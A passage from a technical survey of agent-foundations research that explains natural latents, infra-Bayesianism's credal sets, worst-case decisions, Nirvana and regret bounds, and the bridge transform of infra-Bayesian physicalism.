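This offers some protection against ontological crises. If an agent's goal refers to a natural latent, the agent can recover that latent from a new theory, provided the new theory makes the same predictions about the two parts and fully explains the connection between them. This is progress on the test about goals, but it covers only concepts that meet the conditions, and many pairs of variables have no natural latent. The theorem also doesn't apply to Emmy's place in her model, because Alice and Bob are ordinary Bayesians who are not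 part of what they are modeling.

At the end of 2025, Wentworth called natural latents a "major foothold", perhaps the only rigorous one so far, but wrote that the main effort had moved on to finding the next one. He and Lorell don't yet know what form high-level descriptions should take, how to derive the laws that connect high-level variables, or how to fill in realistic low-level detail. To answer these questions, they are studying both physical systems and how trained neural networks represent them.

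*Natural Abstractions*, an outside review by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, sets out proofs for several of Wentworth's results and criticizes the programme's progress and methods. In the comments on the 2025 update, one reader thought the work had clarified only "extremely toy cases" of what concepts are. Another complained that the work lumps together particular objects, such as one tree, with general concepts, such as "tree". Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has one to ten full-time researchers, and lists related work by Garrabrant and others on causality between levels of abstraction.

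The critics are right that the theorem covers a small part of the subject. It identifies information that agents with different theories can share. Emmy also has to decide when a high-level model is no longer good enough and which more detailed one to use instead, and natural latents don't provide a rule for that.

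## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is true, from 2020

When an embedded agent reasons as a Bayesian, none of its hypotheses is true. In August 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an embedded agent can still believe something true about its world by describing part of it and leaving the rest open. Appel wrote up the theory under the name Diffractor in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) and the posts that follow it, and credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems.

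### A rule for half of the bits

Suppose the world emits an endless sequence of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, but the odd-numbered bits are too hard for the agent to compute, perhaps because they record which computer programs eventually halt. Kosoy used an example like this in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP.

A Bayesian agent's hypotheses are distributions it can compute, and each must assign a probability to every bit, including the odd-numbered ones. Averaging the hypotheses produces another distribution of the same kind. The agent is therefore certain that its whole world is simple enough to compute. Kosoy calls this belief dogmatic, and in this case it is false.

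The inequality behind Solomonoff's convergence theorem still limits the agent's total penalty for bad forecasts, but not its losses from acting on them. Suppose a ticket costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the buyer correctly names the next odd bit, and each odd bit is the one the agent thought less likely, as in Putnam's construction. If the agent assigns probability 0.51 to the next odd bit being 1, it expects to gain 0.01, so it buys a ticket, names 1 and loses 0.5. Its forecasts will drift toward one half, as the inequality requires, but it will buy whenever they aren't exactly one half, so it can lose 0.5 on every odd bit forever. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction to the theory, also motivates it with a thought experiment about Dutch-booking Bayesians, which means selling them bets that are sure to lose.

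Kosoy and Appel's agent can believe that the even bits are 0 and have no opinion about the others. Its hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every even bit is 0 with probability 1. In some of these distributions the odd bits are fair coin tosses, in others they encode solutions to the halting problem, and in others they follow Putnam's construction. The set is easy to describe even though most of its members are not, and it contains the true distribution however complicated the odd bits are. An agent that prepares for the worst member of the set will pay 0.5 for a ticket that an even bit is 0, which is sure to pay 1, and will refuse every ticket on an odd bit.

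Kosoy had earlier generalized logical induction into a forecasting method. Given a list of rules of this kind, the method makes predictions that come to satisfy every true rule on the list. Infra-Bayesianism extends the idea to agents that act.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

A hypothesis in the basic theory is a credal set, meaning a nonempty, closed and convex set $K$ of probability distributions over outcomes. Convex means that $K$ contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains the limit of any sequence of them. If $r(a,y)$ is the reward for action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, the agent chooses

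$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\;\min_{\mu\in K}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(a,y)\big]$$

The agent finds each action's lowest expected reward across the distributions in $K$ and picks the action for which this value is highest. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that requiring closed and convex sets loses no generality, because adding the missing mixtures and limits to a set never changes its worst-case expected reward.

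Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7, and nothing more is known about it. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. A ticket on either side costs 0.5 and pays 1 if that side comes up.

| Decision | Expected gain if heads has chance 0.4 | Expected gain if heads has chance 0.7 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy heads | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
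| Buy tails | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent buys nothing. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the interval would assign heads a probability of 0.55 and buy the heads ticket for an expected gain of 0.05.

The infra-Bayesian would pay at most 0.4 for a heads ticket and 0.3 for a tails ticket. These prices add up to 0.7, while a Bayesian's always add up to 1. People's prices often add up to less than 1 too. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Most people value a $100 bet on the unknown urn less than the same bet on the known one, whichever color they bet on. No single prior can produce this pattern, but an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can. Either bet on that urn is then worth $40, while either bet on the known urn is worth $50.

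Randomizing can also help the agent, though it never helps a Bayesian. If the agent had to buy one of the two coin tickets, it could toss a fair coin of its own to decide which, and its expected gain would be zero wherever in the interval the true probability lay.

All of these ideas predate 2020. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that such models have a long history, and in 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences. Kosoy and Appel generalized the sets and built a theory of learning on them.

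To learn, the agent needs more than one hypothesis. It gives each credal set $K_i$ a prior weight $w_i$ and ranks actions by

$$\sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu\in K_i}\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[r(a,y)\big]$$

Suppose the agent gives half its weight to the interval from 0.4 to 0.7 and half to the interval from 0.65 to 0.8. The heads ticket has a worst case of −0.1 under the first and +0.15 under the second. These average +0.025, so the agent now buys the ticket. Averaging the intervals themselves gives 0.525 to 0.75, which leads to the same decision.

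### Updating without forgetting the other branch

The obvious way to revise a credal set is to apply Bayes's rule to each distribution in it. Combined with the worst-case rule, this makes agents abandon good plans. Diffractor demonstrates the problem with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS, which pay as follows:

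| Coin | Agent says | Reward in COPY | Reward in REVERSE HEADS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which raises its reward in COPY and doesn't lower it in REVERSE HEADS. Before the toss, a plan to name whichever side lands has an expected reward of 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. A plan to say "tails" whatever happens has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 and 0.5, so the agent plans to say "tails" every time.

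Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so Bayes's rule favors neither. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the worst case for both is 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. It no longer takes into account what it would have earned on tails, which differs between the environments.

Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each distribution in the set by a pair $(m,b)$. The measure $m$ is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1, and $b$ is a constant that the agent adds to its expected reward. When the agent observes $h$, each pair changes as follows:

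$$(m,b)\;\mapsto\;\Big(m|_{h},\;\; b+\mathbb E_{m}\big[r\cdot\mathbf 1_{\text{not }h}\big]\Big)$$

The new measure keeps only the histories that agree with $h$, and the constant includes the reward the agent expected from the others. After heads, COPY has a measure of total 0.5 and a constant of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has a measure of total 0.5 and a constant of 0.25. Saying "heads" is then worth $0.5+0.5=1$ in COPY and $0+0.25=0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth $0+0.5=0.5$ in COPY and $0.5+0.25=0.75$ in REVERSE HEADS. These are the same numbers as before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged. Kosoy and Appel call the more general sets infradistributions.

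The method's drawback is that the agent's beliefs are no longer separate from its goals and plans, because the constants depend on its rewards and on what it would have done after tails. An agent that chooses its whole policy at the start and never updates needs only plain credal sets.

### Nirvana

Kosoy's example of bad updating is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that would pay gains $499,950 on average, but an agent that updates on seeing heads and then disregards the tails outcome will refuse.

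Puzzles like this are awkward for standard learning theory because the world responds to the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. An ordinary hypothesis specifies only which observations follow which actions. The agent can't solve this by simulating the predictor, because the predictor is simulating the agent.

The solution is a device called Nirvana. The agent's hypothesis contains one environment for each prediction the predictor might make, plus an invented rule that the agent receives infinite reward if it ever acts contrary to the prediction. Appel calls the imaginary adversary that selects the worst environment "Murphy". Murphy will never select an environment in which the prediction is wrong, since that would be the best possible outcome for the agent.

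In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise.

| Choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed box alone | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
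| Both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes the closed box alone and gets $1,000,000. Without Nirvana, a wrong prediction would yield $0 if the agent took only the closed box and $1,001,000 if it took both. The worst cases would then be $0 for the closed box and $1,000 for both, so the agent would take both boxes and get $1,000.

Believing in Nirvana doesn't harm the agent, because a reliable predictor never lets it find out that the belief is false. Kosoy introduced Nirvana as an ad hoc fix and later found a better justification. If the theory also allows empty sets of distributions, an empty set can represent an impossible event, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. Diffractor wrote afterwards that Nirvana had started as a "weird hack that happens to work" and now follows from the mathematics.

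Infinite reward is a problem for an agent that randomizes, because any chance of contradicting the prediction makes its expected reward infinite. The 2020 posts therefore consider only deterministic policies. To choose randomly, an agent must use a random number generator in its environment, which may be biased, visible to an opponent, or prone to give off heat when the agent enters certain numbers. This is more realistic than the usual assumption that the agent has a private source of randomness that nothing else can affect, and it treats one small part of the agent's machinery as part of the world.

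The device also fails for some puzzles. Suppose the million-dollar box is transparent and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to leave the other box behind on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so nothing refutes the prediction and Murphy can choose this outcome. Kosoy and Appel exclude such cases with a condition called pseudocausality, which requires that what happens to the agent not depend on what it would do in situations that have probability zero. Appel describes a more elaborate and somewhat less elegant treatment of infinite reward that also covers these cases.

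### Learning to do as well as the true hypothesis allows

A theory of learning also needs a proof that its agents learn. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which an agent chooses one of several actions, or arms, on each round and sees what happens. In Kosoy's version, each hypothesis $H$ assigns a credal set $H(x)$ to each arm $x$. On every round an adversary picks any distribution from the set for the chosen arm, and it may take everything that has happened so far into account. The agent knows the list of hypotheses but not which one is true. Its regret after $N$ rounds is

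$$\mathrm{Regret}(N)=N\cdot\max_{x}\min_{\mu\in H(x)}\mathbb E_\mu[r]\;-\;\min_{\text{adversary}}\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}r_n\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward on a round. The first term is what an agent that knew $H$ could guarantee itself, and the second is what the learner gets against the most harmful adversary that $H$ permits.

Kosoy illustrates the setting with traffic lights in a town where residents of one neighborhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. The total number of trips has an unknown but fixed average. The split between beach and cinema can change from day to day with the weather, the films and the lights. Standard bandit theories don't apply, because drivers' behavior isn't random in any fixed way and may change abruptly when a light's timing crosses a threshold. A credal set can fix the average total and leave the split open.

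Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that still fit the data. It selects the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward, plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough, and then removes the hypotheses that the outcome contradicts. The algorithm is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the adversary will do within it. Its regret is at most of order

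$$R\,S^{-1}D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N+D_Z^{2}\,C$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $D_Z$ is the number of dimensions in which hypotheses can vary, $D_W$ is the number of linear conditions that each one imposes, and $C$ is the range of possible rewards. $R$ measures the size of the hypotheses. $S$ measures how sharply the conditions cut through the space of possible outcomes, and the bound gets worse as they approach a grazing angle. The number of arms doesn't appear, so it can be infinite. Since the square root of $N$ grows more slowly than $N$, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. When the hypotheses are separated by a suitable margin, total regret grows only logarithmically.

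The theorem assumes that each credal set restricts only the average outcome, through linear equations. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply. A limited number of parameters must identify the hypothesis, and the equations must be linear in those parameters. Requiring equations is a serious restriction, because many natural partial beliefs are inequalities, such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.7". Kosoy found that simple bandits with hypotheses of that form often have poor regret bounds.

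Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved results for a much wider class of problems. Each round may now be a whole episode with many steps, and a hypothesis can be any assignment of credal sets to actions. They adapt a quantity from ordinary learning theory called the decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much reward an agent could be losing, even with the best choice of odds for its actions, when those actions barely distinguish the truth from its current estimate. The regret over $T$ rounds satisfies

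$$\mathrm{Regret}\;\le\;2T\cdot\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$$

where $\beta$ bounds the total error of the agent's estimates, $\alpha$ bounds the total amount by which they overstate its rewards, and $\delta$ is the chance that either bound fails. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the estimates are good enough, regret grows more slowly than $T$ by a definite power. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve this.

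The estimates come from a betting market that resembles logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's odds stray from its credal set, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor who could profit reliably would eventually hold more than that total, which is impossible, so the odds can't stay wrong for long. The market also needs a pessimist, a bettor who profits when the market overestimates rewards and so drives the estimates down. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm really pays 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction agrees with the hypothesis, but the agent receives less than predicted on every round.

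For the linear bandits of 2024, the new method reduces the factor $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. When the adversary can influence every step of an episode, regret over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. For a million episodes, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

Neither paper gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to run in a reasonable time. The first came in October 2026 from Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Their arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and the agent has to learn linear equations that connect each arm to its average outcome. The algorithm works in blocks:

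1. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen so far.
2. It gives each arm a score, which is the lowest reward that the arm could bring after adding a bonus for outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. The bonus makes unfamiliar arms look attractive.
3. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome is too far outside the ellipsoid to be mere noise. It then enlarges the ellipsoid and returns to step 2.

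The number of blocks grows only logarithmically in $T$, which keeps regret near $\sqrt T$. Kosoy and Pathak had a bound of $T^{2/3}$, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve it to $\sqrt T$.

There is little room to generalize this. If the ball of outcomes is replaced by a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P equals NP. In that case, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. In another example, finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is hard. An embedded agent has limited computing power, so these results matter more for naturalized induction than for a theory of ideal agents.

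### Other agents as part of the unknown

The guarantees also hold when the adversary is a real opponent that the agent can't model. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent learns to secure the value of the game, which is the most it could guarantee if it knew the payoffs.

In the interview with Filan, Kosoy called reflective oracles "very fragile" as a way of handling opponents, because all the players need the same one. Kosoy and Pathak still describe the grain of truth problem as open, although Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented their 2016 paper as a formal solution. Nobody disputes the theorem. The disagreement is about whether its set of strategies is natural enough to count as a solution. Infra-Bayesian players need no shared oracle, but outside zero-sum games they have weaker guarantees. In 2021 Kosoy could only conjecture that they would learn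 to avoid strategies that no rational player would use.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

An agent can't be certain that it won't have a stroke in the next few seconds, so an agent that expected the worst about everything might never do anything useful. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this with a prior over many hypotheses, some of which put a low upper bound on the probability of such a disaster. If the agent learns that one of these is true, it can plan accordingly. It remains pessimistic only where none of its hypotheses gives any guidance.

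The regret bounds partly support this reply. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy note that a low-regret agent will on average earn at least about as much as the most favorable of them guarantees. But this is still a low standard. Suppose the best true hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.4 per round, and the agent earns 0.8 per round for the first thousand rounds. It could then earn nothing for the next thousand and still have no regret, because its average over all 2,000 rounds would be 0.4.

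A stricter standard would compare the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. In multi-step episodes, regret under that standard can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which is a good reason for Appel and Kosoy to choose the weaker one. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) identifies guarantees for general environments as the theory's main motivation. The theory has provided such guarantees in several well-defined settings, but they are weaker than what a Bayesian agent could expect in a favorable environment.

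Choosing the sets is a harder problem, because the worst-case rule does not determine which ones to use. If the coin's interval ran from 0.52 to 0.7 instead of from 0.4 to 0.7, the agent would buy the heads ticket. A set that is too narrow may exclude the truth, but widening it too much leaves the agent without guidance. The theorems also still require a weaker form of realizability, since they assume that the true environment obeys at least one hypothesis on the agent's list.

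But that assumption is much easier to satisfy than the Bayesian one. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict its own movements and the behavior of objects with ordinary probabilities, but can describe people only with sets of probabilities. A designer could plausibly write down a true hypothesis of this kind, but could not write a complete and correct model of the people.

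Infra-Bayesianism lacks an accepted counterpart to the universal prior. Kosoy has suggested describing hypotheses in a logical language in which "and" means the intersection of two sets and "or" means the smallest convex set containing both. Shorter descriptions could then have more weight, as shorter programs do in Solomonoff induction. This remains a proposal, so the theory doesn't yet pass the test on simplicity.

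Many readers have also found the mathematics difficult. adamShimi, who wrote a summary in January 2021, called the original posts "really dense" and hard to fully understand. Kosoy and Appel now recommend that newcomers start with Gelb's introduction instead, because the notation in the original posts is outdated. The papers on regret are easier to approach because they use only credal sets and the standard tools of learning theory. The 2025 paper appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory, one of the field's main venues.

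### The agent is still outside

Infra-Bayesianism makes more progress on the test of size than any earlier approach. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a true hypothesis about a world much larger than itself without needing an oracle, whereas Soares's bounded inductor rules out the world it is in.

The agent is still Cartesian, though. In every theorem from 2024 to 2026, its actions are free inputs to the environment, as in AIXI. The robot with the screwdriver could learn to expect no reward after damaging its circuit board, but it could not learn that the board computes its choices.

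The bounds also don't cover accidents such as a robot destroying its own circuit board. In the bandit problems the agent has the same options on every round, and in the longer problems each episode starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent.

Kosoy saw this gap from the beginning, and in 2021 described applying infra-Bayesianism to embedded agency as a research program still to be carried out. Naturalized induction became a main topic in a second interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). By then Kosoy had extended the theory with the bridge transform, a construction that removes the fixed boundary between agent and environment.

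## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: how it is built, 2021

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) and its companion posts, Kosoy and Appel presented what they call "a formal theory of naturalized induction". The theory keeps infra-Bayesianism's sets of distributions and worst-case rule but drops the fixed channels for actions and observations. Its hypotheses describe a universe from a bird's-eye view, without marking any part of it as the agent. The agent knows its own source code, so it can search that universe for places where the code runs. If the code runs somewhere on a certain input, the agent can expect to perceive that input.

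This plan requires a definition of what it means for a physical universe to run a program, and much of the theory's mathematics constructs that definition.

### Joint beliefs about programs and physics

A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory consists of beliefs that connect the outputs of programs with the state of the physical world. For example, someone who starts a long calculation on a computer doesn't know the result or which number will appear on the screen, but is confident that the two will match.

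Given a finite list of programs, a computational universe assigns an output to each one, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all these assignments. Two programs that each output 0 or 1 give four computational universes. Only one is correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs may not know which. The theory can represent this logical uncertainty. A computational universe assigns an output even to programs that never halt. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy explained that this is harmless because the agent will never have evidence about such an output.

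Each hypothesis has its own set $\Phi$ of possible physical states. A state is a complete history of the universe, and different hypotheses can describe it in different terms, such as tennis balls, bacteria or quantum fields. The designers therefore don't have to commit to one theory of physics in advance, a commitment Soares wanted to avoid in 2015.

A physicalist hypothesis consists of a set $\Phi$ of physical states and a convex set $\Theta$ of distributions over pairs $(y,x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe and $x$ is a state in $\Phi$. Kosoy and Appel use losses where the earlier theory used rewards, so the worst case is the highest expected loss. They also add to $\Theta$ every measure that lies below one of its distributions, so some members of $\Theta$ total less than 1. These additions never change the worst case as long as losses aren't negative, and they make it possible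 to impose a condition on a belief by deleting the cases that violate it.

### When a universe runs a program

Roughly, a universe runs a program if the universe would have looked different had the program's output been different. Consider a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a machine whose lamp shows green or red. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, but it knows how the color depends on it:

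| | Green | Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Output 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities. Here it is

$$d=\tfrac12\big(|0.8-0.3|+|0.2-0.7|\big)=0.5$$

The bottom row of the table adds up to the other 0.5, which is the overlap between the two distributions. This overlap is the upper probability (the highest the hypothesis allows) that the machine does not run the program.

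To see why, suppose the machine first tosses a fair coin. On heads, it runs the program and shows green for 0 and red for 1. On tails, it ignores the program and shows green with probability 0.6. The lamp is then green with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.6=0.8$ if the program's output is 0, and $0.5\times0.6=0.3$ if it is 1. This machine matches the table and runs the program half the time. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* gives the same construction for any two distributions, and proves that the chance of running the program can't be lower than $d$.

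The chance that the program is run can be higher, because a machine might always run it and then scramble the answer before lighting the lamp. The probability can therefore be anything from 0.5 to 1. If the output made no difference to the lamp, $d$ would be 0, and the machine might never run the program. If the lamp were always green for 0 and always red for 1, $d$ would be 1, and the machine would certainly run it.

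### The bridge transform

The bridge transform extends this reasoning to any number of programs. It starts from a hypothesis about computational universes and physical states and adds a third variable, $\alpha$, for the facts about computations that are manifest in the physical state. Kosoy and Appel represent these facts by the set of computational universes consistent with them, so $\alpha$ is a subset of $\Gamma$, and a smaller subset means that more facts are manifest.

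*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later restatement of the theory, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every computational universe in $\alpha$ gives the answer 63, something in the physical universe has computed 7 × 9. If one of them gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. Facts can also be partly manifest. If $\alpha$ contains all the computational universes in which two programs have the same output, you can tell from the physical state that the outputs agree but not what they are.

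In symbols, let $\theta(y,\alpha,x)$ be a distribution over the three variables, or a measure with a smaller total. It belongs to the bridge transform of $\Theta$, written $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives weight only to cases in which $y$ belongs to $\alpha$, so that the true outputs are consistent with the manifest facts.
2. For every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$, the measure $\theta_s$ belongs to $\Theta$, where

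$$\theta_s(y',x)=\sum_{\alpha\,:\,y'\in\alpha}\;\;\sum_{y\,:\,s(y)=y'}\theta(y,\alpha,x)$$

The function $s$ changes the outputs of programs but not the manifest facts or the physical state. The formula then drops every case in which the new outputs contradict the manifest facts, and the original hypothesis must allow all the remaining cases. So if a fact about a computation isn't manifest, it could have been different without any change in the physical state.

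The following measure meets both conditions in the example of the lamp. It describes a case in which the program's output is 0:

| Manifest fact | Green | Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output is 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The columns add up to 0.8 and 0.2, as the hypothesis requires. Now let $s$ change the output to 1. The top row contradicts the new output and drops out, leaving the bottom row, with 0.3 for green and 0.2 for red. This passes the test, because the hypothesis allows up to 0.3 for green and 0.7 for red when the output is 1. The measure would fail if the bottom row had 0.4 for green. The 0.2 for red can't be larger either, because the hypothesis allows no more than 0.2 for red when the output is 0. The bottom row therefore can't total more than 0.5.

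Moving all the weight to the top row would also satisfy both conditions, so the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running. This leads to the monotonicity principle, the theory's most disputed feature.

Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties. Discarding $\alpha$ recovers the original hypothesis. If one treats the manifest facts as the physical state and repeats the transform, no further facts become manifest. A more detailed description of physics can reveal more computations, but adding random noise that doesn't depend on any program reveals none. These properties make the definition reasonable, but they don't show that it is the only reasonable one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests looking for a list of properties that only one transform satisfies, and also defines a second transform.

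### Combining hypotheses

The agent has a prior weight for each hypothesis, and it must apply the bridge transform to each one before averaging them. Suppose that under one hypothesis the lamp is green exactly when the program's output is 0, and under another exactly when the output is 1. The machine runs the program in both cases. But an equal mixture of the two makes green and red equally likely whatever the output is, so the lamp's color no longer depends on the output. Transforming the mixture would wrongly allow that the machine never runs the program.

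If $\zeta_i$ is the weight of hypothesis $\Theta_i$, the agent's overall belief is therefore

$$B=\sum_i \zeta_i\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

with the physical states left out after each transform. They have to go, because each hypothesis describes them in its own terms. The variables that remain, $y$ and $\alpha$, mean the same thing in every hypothesis.

Kosoy and Appel want the weights to favor simple hypotheses, but they didn't define a particular prior. Kosoy suggested to Filan that one could adapt Solomonoff's construction by letting its programs consult an oracle whose answers are unknown. The unknown answers would supply the Knightian uncertainty.

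### Why ordinary probabilities make every program run

The theory needs sets of distributions even to ask whether a program is running. Suppose the lamp is green half the time whatever the program outputs, so the machine has no need to run it. A Bayesian agent who considers both outputs equally likely has a single joint distribution:

| | Green | Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
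| Output 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

We could try to represent the possibility that the program is not running by giving a weight of 0.1 to the case in which the output is 0, the lamp is green and no fact about the output is manifest. The bridge transform tests this by changing every output to 1. This adds the 0.1 to the 0.25 already in the cell for output 1 and green, making 0.35. The hypothesis allows only 0.25 there, so the test fails. The same happens in every other cell. The output must therefore be manifest in any member of the transform whose probabilities add up to 1, so the program always seems to be running.

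An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the output doesn't have this problem. Its set of distributions includes one in which the output is certainly 0 and one in which it is certainly 1. In both, the lamp is equally likely to be green or red. Changing the output turns one distribution into the other, so the test succeeds and the program may not be running.

A related case is a fact the agent is sure of. If every distribution in a hypothesis agrees that 7 × 9 is 63, the bridge transform treats that fact as manifest everywhere. Whether a universe runs a program then seems to depend on what somebody believes about it. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent who has learned the fact is itself part of the universe, so the fact now has a physical record. Their reply doesn't cover a hypothesis the agent is only considering, where the fact counts as manifest even if nobody in that universe has worked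 it out. Kosoy and Appel leave open whether the manifest facts are objective.

### How the agent finds itself

The list of programs must include the agent's own. Its source code, $G$, takes a history of past actions and observations and returns the next action, so each history $h$ gives a separate computation $G(h)$. If the output of $G(h)$ is manifest, the universe contains the agent with $h$ as its memory.

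In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers what the universe would be like if its program, given the red room as input, decided to lift its left hand, and what it would be like if the program decided to lift its right. If the two universes differ, the universe is running the agent's program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. The agent needs no separate rule to translate particles into perceptions, but its hypothesis must be detailed enough to relate particles to the outputs of $G$.

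To see what the manifest facts look like, suppose the agent lifts its left or right hand, sees a red or green room, and then lifts a hand again. It can face five situations: the start, and the four combinations of first action and color. A policy specifies left or right for each, so there are $2^5=32$ policies. If the agent lifts its left hand, sees red and then lifts its right hand, its decisions in two of the five situations become manifest. The other three remain open, so $\alpha$ contains the $2^3=8$ policies that agree with what happened.

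The robot with the screwdriver can use the same kind of reasoning. Under a suitable hypothesis, if $G$ decides to push the screwdriver through the circuit board, nothing physical afterwards depends on what $G$ would output for any later history, so those outputs need no longer be manifest. The robot can therefore represent the end of its own reasoning and the broken board that causes it, whereas AIXI can represent only the end of its percepts.

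The theory doesn't count copies. If the universe runs $G$ on a given history, it makes no difference whether one machine does so or eighty. Kosoy thinks the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, and perhaps they still do when they stand side by side, but it is unclear whether a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors is one copy or two. Runs with different inputs do count separately, so a hypothesis can predict both that the agent will see the red room and that it will see the green one.

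### What a different policy would have led to

The agent chooses a complete policy in advance and doesn't revise it by updating. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, it keeps only the part of its belief $B$ in which $G$ acts as $\pi$ prescribes and finds the highest expected loss within that part.

A single distribution would fail here too. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and a Bayesian agent gives itself a 1% chance of following some policy. Deleting the cases where it follows another policy leaves measures with a total of at most 0.01, so the policy's expected loss would be at most 0.01, however bad its consequences. A policy with probability zero would have no loss, like the imaginary Nirvana of the earlier theory. Under complete Knightian uncertainty about its own behavior, the agent has full distributions for every policy, so it can compare the policies properly.

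Kosoy and Appel still had to decide which runs of $G$ to count when evaluating a policy. Counting all of them would keep the agent from learning, because somebody might run its program on false memories. In the small example, the agent lifts its left hand at the start, but an experimenter could start a copy that remembers lifting its right hand and seeing a green room. If the agent has to allow for such copies when it decides how to act on a memory, it can't rely on that memory or learn from it.

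Their solution, which they call the fair counterfactual, holds the policy responsible only for real memories. A history $h$ counts as one if it meets two conditions:

1. The universe has run $G$ on every earlier stage of the history, and $G$ took the actions that the history records.
2. Any results in the history that came from the agent's computer are correct. The theory gives the agent a computer on which it can run other programs as experiments.

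Continuity here concerns the sequence of inputs. An agent that sleeps and wakes with its memories intact meets the first condition because nothing is missing from the sequence. A copy that begins with invented memories fails this condition, so the agent treats the copy's behavior as outside its control.

The loss of a policy is then

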